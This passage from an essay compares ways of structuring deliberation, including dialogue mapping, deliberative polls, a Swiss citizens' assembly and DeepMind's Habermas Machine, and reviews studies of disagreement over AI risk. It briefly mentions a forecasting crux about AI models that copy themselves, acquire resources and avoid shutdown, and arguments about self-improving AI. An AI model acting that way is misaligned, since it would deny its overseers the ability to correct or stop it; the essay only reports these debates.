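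The evidence that dialogue mapping improves meetings is weaker, because it consists mostly of practitioners' testimony, along with the demand for Selvin's services. Buckingham Shum and colleagues report that after a while people become noticeably unhappy when the mapper leaves out something they said. They have also seen a map calm a seemingly polarised meeting by showing that people were interpreting the same question differently. These observations are plausible and come from people who have watched many meetings, but groups that disliked their first session probably didn't book another or appear in a case study.

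Even advocates of dialogue mapping agree that it slows meetings down. The magazine Dr. Dobb's, reporting on one of Conklin's workshops, found his case compelling but warned about the slower pace and said that people may see the facilitator as disruptive. Buckingham Shum and colleagues call this "beneficial slowing down" when a mapper does it well. The slower pace probably helps when people are talking past each other, but it doesn't help a meeting that was already going well.

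Mutual understanding is the claimed benefit that matters most for contested problems, but the evidence for it consists of encouraging stories, with no direct measurements. One of Selvin's early successes was with staff from different parts of a human resources department who were setting up a single telephone number for employees' questions. Their comments suggested that they were listening to each other and learning about each other's work more attentively than before. But they worked for the same employer and all wanted the telephone line to succeed.

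Researchers in New Zealand came closer to a real policy dispute when they tried a related method, Issues Mapping, with scientists and community activists on different sides of the debate about genetic engineering. The participants and researchers judged that it helped to break down each side's stereotypes of the other, increase mutual understanding, reduce conflict and find policy options that everyone in the group could accept. This is the most relevant result, but it comes from the first use of a new method, and people who agree to sit down with their opponents may be more open-minded than those who refuse. It also doesn't show whether the same people would have done as well in a day of well-run conversation without diagrams.

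There is almost no evidence that dialogue mapping leads to better decisions. Kim thought it had influenced a project's outcome, but that could be true even if the outcome was no better. Stumpf's comparison gives a reason to doubt that it does, because IBIS has no separate place for criteria and includes no guidance on how to weigh the options or reach agreement. Unless someone adds a question about criteria, a group can build a long, thoughtful branch about repairing the library and never ask whether moving it would better meet the same criteria.

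Decisions about wicked problems are also hard to evaluate, since by definition nobody can show that an answer was correct. Researchers could still check narrower outcomes, such as whether groups that used dialogue mapping foresaw more of the side effects that later appeared, or whether they had to reopen the decision within a year because somebody had misunderstood it.

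## What the evidence says about other structured deliberation

Researchers have tested some other kinds of structured deliberation far more carefully than dialogue mapping, often with control groups and sometimes with thousands of people. But they have mostly measured whether people change their opinions or approve of a shared statement. People can do both without learning to explain an opponent's position, so good results on these measures are only weak evidence of shared understanding.

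### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population and survey its opinions. The participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other, then answer the same survey again. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?* (2026), a newspaper column.

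A control group answers the survey without deliberating. Suppose support for a rule about AI in hiring rises by 12 points among the participants and by 5 among the controls, because of a scandal in the news that week. Deliberation then probably accounts for only the other 7 points. The comparison still can't show whether the briefing, the experts or the discussion caused the change, because the controls had none of them.

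America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in 2019, brought together 523 Americans. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%. The two parties moved closer together on 22 of 26 sharply partisan proposals. Bzdek, whose column reports these results, is sympathetic to Fishkin's deliberative polling method, and Bzdek's newspaper planned to work with a company that builds tools for it. The column gives no figures for a control group, though opinions on immigration rarely change this much on their own.

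Fishkin attributes this to participants learning new facts. Many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed a lot of crime, and the evidence they heard suggested otherwise. Democrats learned what the bonds would cost. If he is right, deliberative polls help most with the factual part of a dispute, and their results are a poor guide to what happens when both sides already know the main facts, as experts who disagree about AI risk often do.

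*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll that used the same method to discuss Colorado's AI law, which dealt with software that makes predictions and decisions about people rather than chatbots. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use such software. The lab's summary does not include the changes in opinion, which are in a separate final report.

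The Colorado sample is so small that only large changes would be informative. Each of the 52 participants counts for about two percentage points, and an ordinary survey of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points. Surveying the same people twice reduces the noise, but comparing them with a control group of 67 adds some back.

Colorado has since replaced the law. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the original would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and notify consumers before using one for a consequential decision. Rice's *SB 189* (2026) reports that the governor had doubts about the law from the day of signing. After negotiations failed in 2025, the governor convened a working group, which proposed lighter duties for business.

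This points to a general weakness of deliberative polls. Organisers have to write the questions before anyone deliberates so that they can compare the answers. If the participants decide that the questions miss the real problem, or if the legislature changes the proposal, the survey can't record that. A mapper can add a new question at any point in a meeting.

### A citizens' assembly on AI

A citizens' assembly brings together a small, roughly representative group to learn about an issue and write recommendations. Its members choose the questions. In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends on AI policy, according to *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), a report by the EPFL AI Center, the university centre that organised the assembly. Utah's forum on AI policy also had 40 participants, according to KSL's *Utahns speak their minds on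 AI policy* (2026).

The Swiss organisers started with 7,000 random addresses. From these, 734 people answered a survey about AI, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew the 40 members from those 177, adjusting each person's chance of selection so the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics.

The volunteers were somewhat better educated than the survey's respondents, and a smaller share were on the political right (7% against 11%). The draw partly corrected these differences but did not adjust for attitudes to AI or trust in universities. People who distrust universities are less likely to spend two weekends at one.

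On the first weekend, the members heard from experts and two national politicians, and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend, they narrowed these to five issues, set objectives for each and drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated the drafts and voted when it had to choose, while someone edited the text on a large screen so everyone could check the wording. They finished with 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

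In an exit survey of 39 members, members reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. The change was statistically significant, but without a control group nobody can tell whether the deliberation caused it. The members might have read something encouraging in the fortnight between the weekends. They might also have warmed to their hosts, since a professor from the AI centre gave the introductory talk. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who are new to a subject can't easily notice what an introduction leaves out.

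The survey of 734 people doesn't show how much people would have changed their minds without the assembly, because EPFL AI Center reports only their answers from before it. The organisers could have estimated this cheaply by surveying the 137 volunteers they hadn't chosen, who were similar to the participants, before and after the assembly.

The list of proposals also doesn't show how the assembly reached them. In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members ask for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of the 20 proposals deals directly with losing control of it. The list includes no vote totals or rejected arguments, so readers can't tell whether the members heard good reasons to worry less, thought Switzerland could do little about it, or ran out of time.

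### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that drafts a statement for a group to endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The participants never talk to each other. Instead, the process runs as follows:

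1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. A language model uses the opinions to draft many candidate statements, perhaps 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on the opinion that person wrote.
4. The system holds a simulated election, with the predicted rankings as the votes, to choose which candidates to show the group.
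5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements using the critiques, holds another simulated election, and asks the participants to rank the results.

At the end, the participants choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. A question takes about 15 minutes.

The simulated election compares the candidate statements in pairs. Suppose five people are discussing the Mill Road library, and the machine has drafted three statements: A supports closing it, B supports waiting for a quotation for the roof, and C supports repairing it. The machine predicts that two people would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins, though only one person would put it first. The voting rule also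 prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

The example shows the method's appeal and its main danger. B may be the wisest course, or it may win only because it puts off the decision.

### What the experiments found

The main evidence comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which reports experiments with 5,734 British participants. One experiment compared the AI mediator with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, one member acted as the human mediator and wrote statements for the other five. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time.

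The machine only modestly outperformed the human mediators, who had some training and the promise of a bonus but were not professionals. They also had no chance to revise their statements after hearing critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

Other groups used the machine without a human competitor. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured agreement in each group as the gap between the percentage who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed, so a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person switching sides in a group of five changes the score by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equal to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous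 rose from 23% to 39%.

Agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence after human mediators' statements when these beat the machine's. The useful part may therefore be a good statement of common ground, whether a person or a machine writes it.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose above the minority's share, to 0.36, probably because people in the minority had more to object to. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

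The team also ran a virtual assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, though without the expert testimony that assemblies usually include. Opinion across the groups shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model that was already old in 2024. The researchers found that it still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model they had not trained for the task. This is a reason to test a new mediator before trusting it, although today's models are much stronger and might reverse the result.

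Many of the same researchers reassessed the machine in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, January 2026). They describe the extra weight on minority views as over-weighting, and note that a designer could deliberately amplify a minority by changing how the election counts votes. So the right weight is a political choice. They also warn that the model may predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who don't write in standard English, and that participants could misstate their opinions to influence the result. They acknowledge that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

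*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a later experiment that tested a different use of AI, so it is not a replication. Before discussing an issue in groups, some participants reflected on it with an AI, others did a static version of the exercise, and a control group did neither. During the reflection stage, 30% of the AI group changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the static group and 17% of the control group. After the group discussions, the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group had shrunk by 0.56 points with AI reflection, 0.45 with the static version and 0.37 in the control group, so opinions converged even without AI-guided reflection beforehand.

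### Participation, equality and deliberation

Fishkin argues that democratic reforms face a trilemma between participation, political equality and deliberation, since improving two tends to damage the third. A national vote includes everyone and counts their votes equally, but most voters won't have studied the issue. An online forum can combine wide participation with serious discussion, but organised interests and people with spare time will dominate it. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies protect equality and deliberation by limiting participation to a small group.

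In May 2026, California opened its online programme, Engaged California, to every resident who wanted to comment on AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the most support: making companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for its safe use. Because participants volunteered rather than being randomly selected, their priorities may differ from those of Californians in general.

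Technology could ease the trilemma by making deliberation cheaper. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out that most of the evidence that deliberation reduces polarisation came from in-person meetings, but Stanford now runs polls on an online platform with AI assistance. One in November 2025 gathered 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, according to Stanford FSI, the university's international studies institute. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated AI-moderated discussions on this platform as highly as human-moderated ones. That AI only managed the conversation and did not draft statements.

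The Habermas Machine could in principle handle far more people than a human mediator, but feeding it 1,000 opinions at once might produce a bland statement that nobody could check. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at each level and see where their own point was dropped. The proposal is untested, and repeated rounds of compromise might make the final statement even blander.

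Human attention is a harder limit. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators save the mediator's time but not the participants', who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would increase nominal participation, but the people themselves would learn much less, and the main thing deliberative polls seem to achieve is changing people's minds through learning.

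### What each method produces

These methods treat disagreement very differently, which matters when choosing one.

| Method | Result | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | The share of people holding each opinion, before and after | The numbers show its size but not the reasons for it |
| Citizens' assembly | A list of proposals | Most of it disappears after the votes |
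| Habermas Machine | A statement that the group endorses | It survives only if the statement describes it |
| Dialogue mapping | A map of questions, ideas and arguments | The map keeps the reasons but doesn't show how many people accept them |

A legislator who wants to know whether voters would accept approval of AI models before release needs something like a deliberative poll. But the map showed that supporters of approval may want very different laws, which a poll would not show.

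An agreed statement could preserve more disagreement than the Habermas Machine's statements usually do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later meeting. Such a statement would be close to a one-paragraph summary of a dialogue map. But the machine's designers trained it to win endorsement, so it would need a different goal to produce such statements reliably.

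*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* distinguishes AI that finds agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates the agreed statement. Pol.is, an online platform, takes the first approach. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that different groups support. Participants don't have to accept new wording written by AI, but a vote on a single sentence reveals little about the voter's reasons.

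### Whether the agreement is real

Vague wording and social pressure can produce false agreement here, as in a mapping session, and the Swiss assembly was vulnerable to both. Its members finished their proposals together, in public, on the last afternoon. Under one of their five issues, they asked for "healthy, responsible and ethical use" of AI, which both supporters and opponents of chatbots in schools could endorse. The proposed tax on providers whose AI destroys jobs is harder to dismiss as false agreement, because some people would clearly lose from it.

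Deliberative polls are less exposed to group pressure, since participants record their final opinions individually in a survey and don't have to agree on any text. Pressure in the small groups could still affect their opinions, and comparing them with a control group wouldn't separate that effect from the rest of the deliberation, because the control group experiences neither.

The Habermas Machine removes most face-to-face pressure by keeping participants apart. They almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they also have no chance to build trust, which they may need when they carry out what they agreed on.

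Vague wording can't fully explain the machine's results. Participants also rated fixed positions such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the process, and these ratings converged. A vague statement might be easy to approve, but it would not by itself change anyone's answer to a separate question about taxes.

Some of the endorsement may still have been superficial. In 60% of cases participants said their view hadn't changed, yet in 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. In at least a quarter of cases, then, participants said both. The machine may have expressed their views better than they had, or the statement may have been vague enough for them to read their own views into it. A researcher could check which it was much as a mapper would, by asking each participant what the statement implies for a particular case,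 such as whether a named tax should rise.

The answers in these experiments had no consequences, so participants had little reason to bargain or bluff. Tessler, Evans and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

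## What happened when people who disagree about AI worked together

People with settled views on AI risk are likely to be harder to persuade than the volunteers who tried the Habermas Machine. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration with 22 people who held opposed views on AI risk. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find or test the sources of their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two sides could summarise each other's arguments well but hardly changed their forecasts.

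### Eight weeks of argument

In a larger forecasting tournament that the institute had run in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some commentators, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had too little time to absorb them.

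For the follow-up, the institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. It found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. It also looked for people who would collaborate well, so they were probably easier to work with than most people who argue about AI.

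The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with somebody from the other side. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Institute staff moderated about 35 of the calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative.

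The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Part of the difference arose because the institute gave the sceptics extra reading and three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. It gave the concerned participants no equivalent material on the case for scepticism. The study is therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades sceptics than of whether the case for scepticism persuades concerned people.

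The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave a reason from outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and they thought governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. There was no control group of similar people who only followed the news for eight weeks, so nobody can say how much of this modest progress toward agreement came from the discussions.

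### Whether they understood each other

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants said the sceptics' best arguments were that extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing every last person is hard, and that the case for risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics gave much the same arguments for their own side. They could also state the concerned side's case that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue human aims, and that competition makes developers careless.

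The clearest mismatch was about precaution. Sceptics were much more likely to say that one of the best arguments for concern is that people should be very careful about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. The concerned side seldom made this argument, presumably because they don't think the danger is unlikely.

These summaries are better evidence of shared understanding than anything in the studies of dialogue mapping, but they don't fully establish it. The researchers judged whether the summaries matched, and didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. The researchers surveyed participants only at the end, so the results can't show how many of the arguments participants already knew when they arrived.

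### The search for cruxes

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

The two sides' best cruxes, the questions whose answers they would learn most from, hardly overlapped. For the concerned, the best crux was whether well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. That wouldn't change the median sceptic's view at all, and the median sceptic would learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried. Both sides probably treated a change of mind as a sign of good new evidence, but they trusted that sign mainly when it came from people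 who already reasoned as they did.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant on either side wouldn't change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before deploying them. Participants may still have thought testing was useful, since a government might require it because AI had become more dangerous, and the added danger could offset the benefit of testing.

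Participants also interpreted the same event in opposite ways. Ten of the 22 thought that a year of global economic growth above 15% would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

The question that stood out for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

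### How much a crux can narrow a disagreement

Both people can learn a lot from a crux without moving any closer together on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of questions about as informative as a typical participant's best one, each about an event with a 20% chance of happening. A concerned participant who starts at 25% would move to 6.2% if the event happened and to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.37% if it happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. If both were thinking about the same event, the gap between them would shrink from 24 percentage points to about 3 if it happened and grow to about 29 if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average gap would still be about 24 points.

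| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap in points | Disagreement on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 | 0.84 |
| If the event happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.83 | 0.02 |
| If it doesn't (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.29 | 1.36 |

If the event happens, the two people will almost agree. But there is an 80% chance that it won't, and then they will be further apart than when they started. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, or 24 points, the same as their starting gap.

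The same would happen with other numbers. A consistent forecast is already the average of the forecasts a person would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For example, the concerned participant's 25% is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%. When two people use the same weights, the expected gap between their forecasts can't be smaller than the current gap, but it can be larger if one of the answers would reverse which of them has the higher forecast.

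Percentage points may be the wrong scale, because going from 0.1% to 1% is a bigger change of mind than going from 20% to 20.9%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measure disagreement logarithmically. They ask how much each person would gain, under a standard scoring rule for forecasts, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. For two forecasts *p* and *q*, the two gains add up to:

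(*p* − *q*) × [ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))]

The last column of the table shows the results. The expected disagreement after the answer is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 1.36, or about 1.09, which is 30% more than the 0.84 they started with. On this scale too, resolving a crux won't, on average, bring two people closer if they agree on how likely it is.

A useful crux is therefore one whose likelihood people dispute, like the METR question. Rosenberg and colleagues work through that question for a typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, who began 22.7 percentage points apart. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.20%, gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the dangerous abilities, and would move to 0.22% if they did and 0.196% if they didn't. Yael started at 22.9%, gave the finding a 31.5% chance, and would move to 30.5% if it happened and 19.4% if it didn't.

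To calculate one expected result for the pair, Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of the odds to combine the two probabilities into 22.17%. The expected disagreement then falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic scale. They express this as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original gap. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7. By either calculation, the best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks should narrow the gap by about one point.

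Most of that narrowing would come from evaluators not finding the abilities by the end of 2030. In that case, Yael will be a little less worried and Blake's view will hardly have changed. If evaluators do find them, both will be more worried, but Yael's forecast will rise so much more than Blake's that the gap will grow to about 30 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a hypothetical crux that is nearly perfect. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their whole disagreement about extinction comes from an economic forecast, so in 2030 they will agree. The participants found no question like this about AI risk.

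All these figures assume that people know how they would react to future events, and they may not. One question asked whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if that happened. After about an hour on a fuller version of the question, the median was 17%, which is lower than the group's forecast without the incidents.

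### Why the gap survives

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Both sides gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

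The two sides also reason differently about events with no precedent. Sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die by 2100, while the concerned argued that many would have to go right for humanity to survive. If either outcome required five independent steps, each with an even chance, its probability would be about 3%. The arithmetic is valid in both cases, so the dispute is about which outcome to treat as the default. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would settle that.

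One way to try to settle the disagreement is to compare the two sides' records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* scores the 38 of 172 questions from 2022 that had answers by the time it was written. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

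This counts against the superforecasters' judgement of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill anyone. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on them had almost no correlation with people's forecasts of long-run risk.

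### Eleven points of agreement

Two well-known accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades.

That July, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. They looked for predictions about the next few years on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of points on which the camps agreed, and the other authors rewrote it until it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November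 2025. It contains eleven statements.

The first five points of agreement are mostly predictions. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. If strong AGI arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. AI will probably match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. It may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

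The other six points of agreement are mostly about policy. Both camps consider alignment unsolved, want to keep today's AI from controlling critical systems, and support independent audits and whistleblower protections. They want governments to build up technical expertise, and they think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. They also agree that improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous.

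Cautious wording accounts for some of this agreement. The authors say it is "possible" that AI will outscore the best humans on a long list of benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that none of them would be that surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Two people can accept both statements while giving the events very different odds. The statement about strong AGI arriving soon is more substantial. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. That is a crux for them, but it may take most of the decade to resolve.

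### What the shared forecasts could settle

The prediction about benchmarks could come true without bringing the two camps closer to agreement, because Kapoor and Narayanan don't think high scores on such tests mean AI can do the corresponding jobs. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

*AI 2027* accepts that there is an important gap between test scores and usefulness, but disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about its size. It treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. On its view, high scores on those benchmarks would probably be a reason to expect faster progress, while Kapoor and Narayanan would still want to see whether the AI could do the work.

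The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but they didn't say whether a mathematical proof would count. If it did, Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that a proof needs no experiments. Their argument for slow progress concerns fields such as medicine and economic policy, where learning something new requires experiments on people.

The agreement about dates looks the most fragile. All the authors thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". On that side, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date at the time was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035, all later than the dates they had given in April 2025.

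The two camps had reached the same answer by different arguments. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, so evidence that this was close would be a reason to move its dates earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan would have much less reason to move theirs, because they think building strong AGI requires feedback from the real world, which faster research inside a company doesn't supply. A map of the reasons behind each statement would show that such evidence could end the agreement.

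### Why the two camps name different cruxes

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Scott Alexander and his co-authors call self-improving AI the key disagreement between the two sides. They expect AI companies to use AI to develop better AI, which will then speed up the research further. They argue that companies can adopt their own models without waiting for regulators or cautious customers, and that once they have superintelligence, they can use it to remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. If they are right, what happens inside a few companies will determine nearly everything else.

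Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that self-improvement isn't a crux for them. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that deployment depends on institutions, laws and habits that a better-designed model can't change by itself. AI could therefore improve its own design very quickly without transforming the world at the same speed. They add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

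They do concede elsewhere that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. That would make recursive self-improvement at least a weak crux for them by the measures Rosenberg and colleagues used. It still matters much less to them than to Alexander, who was surprised that their original essay barely mentioned it.

The camps disagree even about things people can already observe, such as how quickly AI is spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that hospitals and courts still mostly rely on decades-old statistical methods for high-stakes predictions. They added that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answered with a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. All of these figures could be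 accurate, because Kapoor and Narayanan are asking how far institutions have changed, while their opponents are asking how fast AI is being adopted by the keenest users, whom they expect to set the pace.

Sometimes the two sides interpret the same sentence differently. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution on the African savannah had put no pressure on humans to become perfect forecasters, so there must be room for improvement. But Kapoor and Narayanan count a person's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, and they were comparing AI with teams of experts who use their own software. Kapoor and Narayanan read Alexander's reply several times and still couldn't tell exactly where they and Alexander agreed and disagreed.

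They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and testing it would raise a similar problem. If an AI were much better than professional canvassers at raising donations, the two sides would still have to agree on whether giving money away is against the donor's self-interest.

### Conversation instead of rebuttal

Kapoor and Narayanan declined to answer Alexander point by point because they expected to talk past him, as they thought he had talked past them. They prefer moderated conversations, and had held eight to ten in about a year. People talking face to face can catch a misreading within a minute, whereas in an exchange of essays each side may build thousands of words on it. The conversations stay private until both sides have edited them, which makes it easier to ask a question that might sound stupid.

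This preference is sensible, and it fits the case for having a mapper check each point with the person who made it. But it comes from two people who like the format, and written replies have advantages too. Alexander and his colleagues quoted long passages of the original essay and answered them in order, so readers can judge whether the answers were fair. An edited conversation may leave out moments when someone had no answer.

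Participants in the 2023 study had about 35 hours of moderated calls between them. Afterwards they could describe each other's reasons but still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. One explanation is that each side had already heard most of the other's evidence and given it less weight. It is useful to learn that a thoughtful person finds that evidence convincing, but hearing it again adds no new facts.

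People who still disagree this much can want some of the same policies. One sceptic in the study thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Kapoor and Narayanan likewise consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs, and the audits and whistleblower protections in the joint essay are examples of such common ground. The overlap is likely to shrink as measures require greater sacrifices. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may support halting AI development for a decade, while someone who puts it at 0.12% will probably want more evidence first, even if each can explain exactly why the other disagrees.

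## Diagrams and probability trees of the AI risk debate

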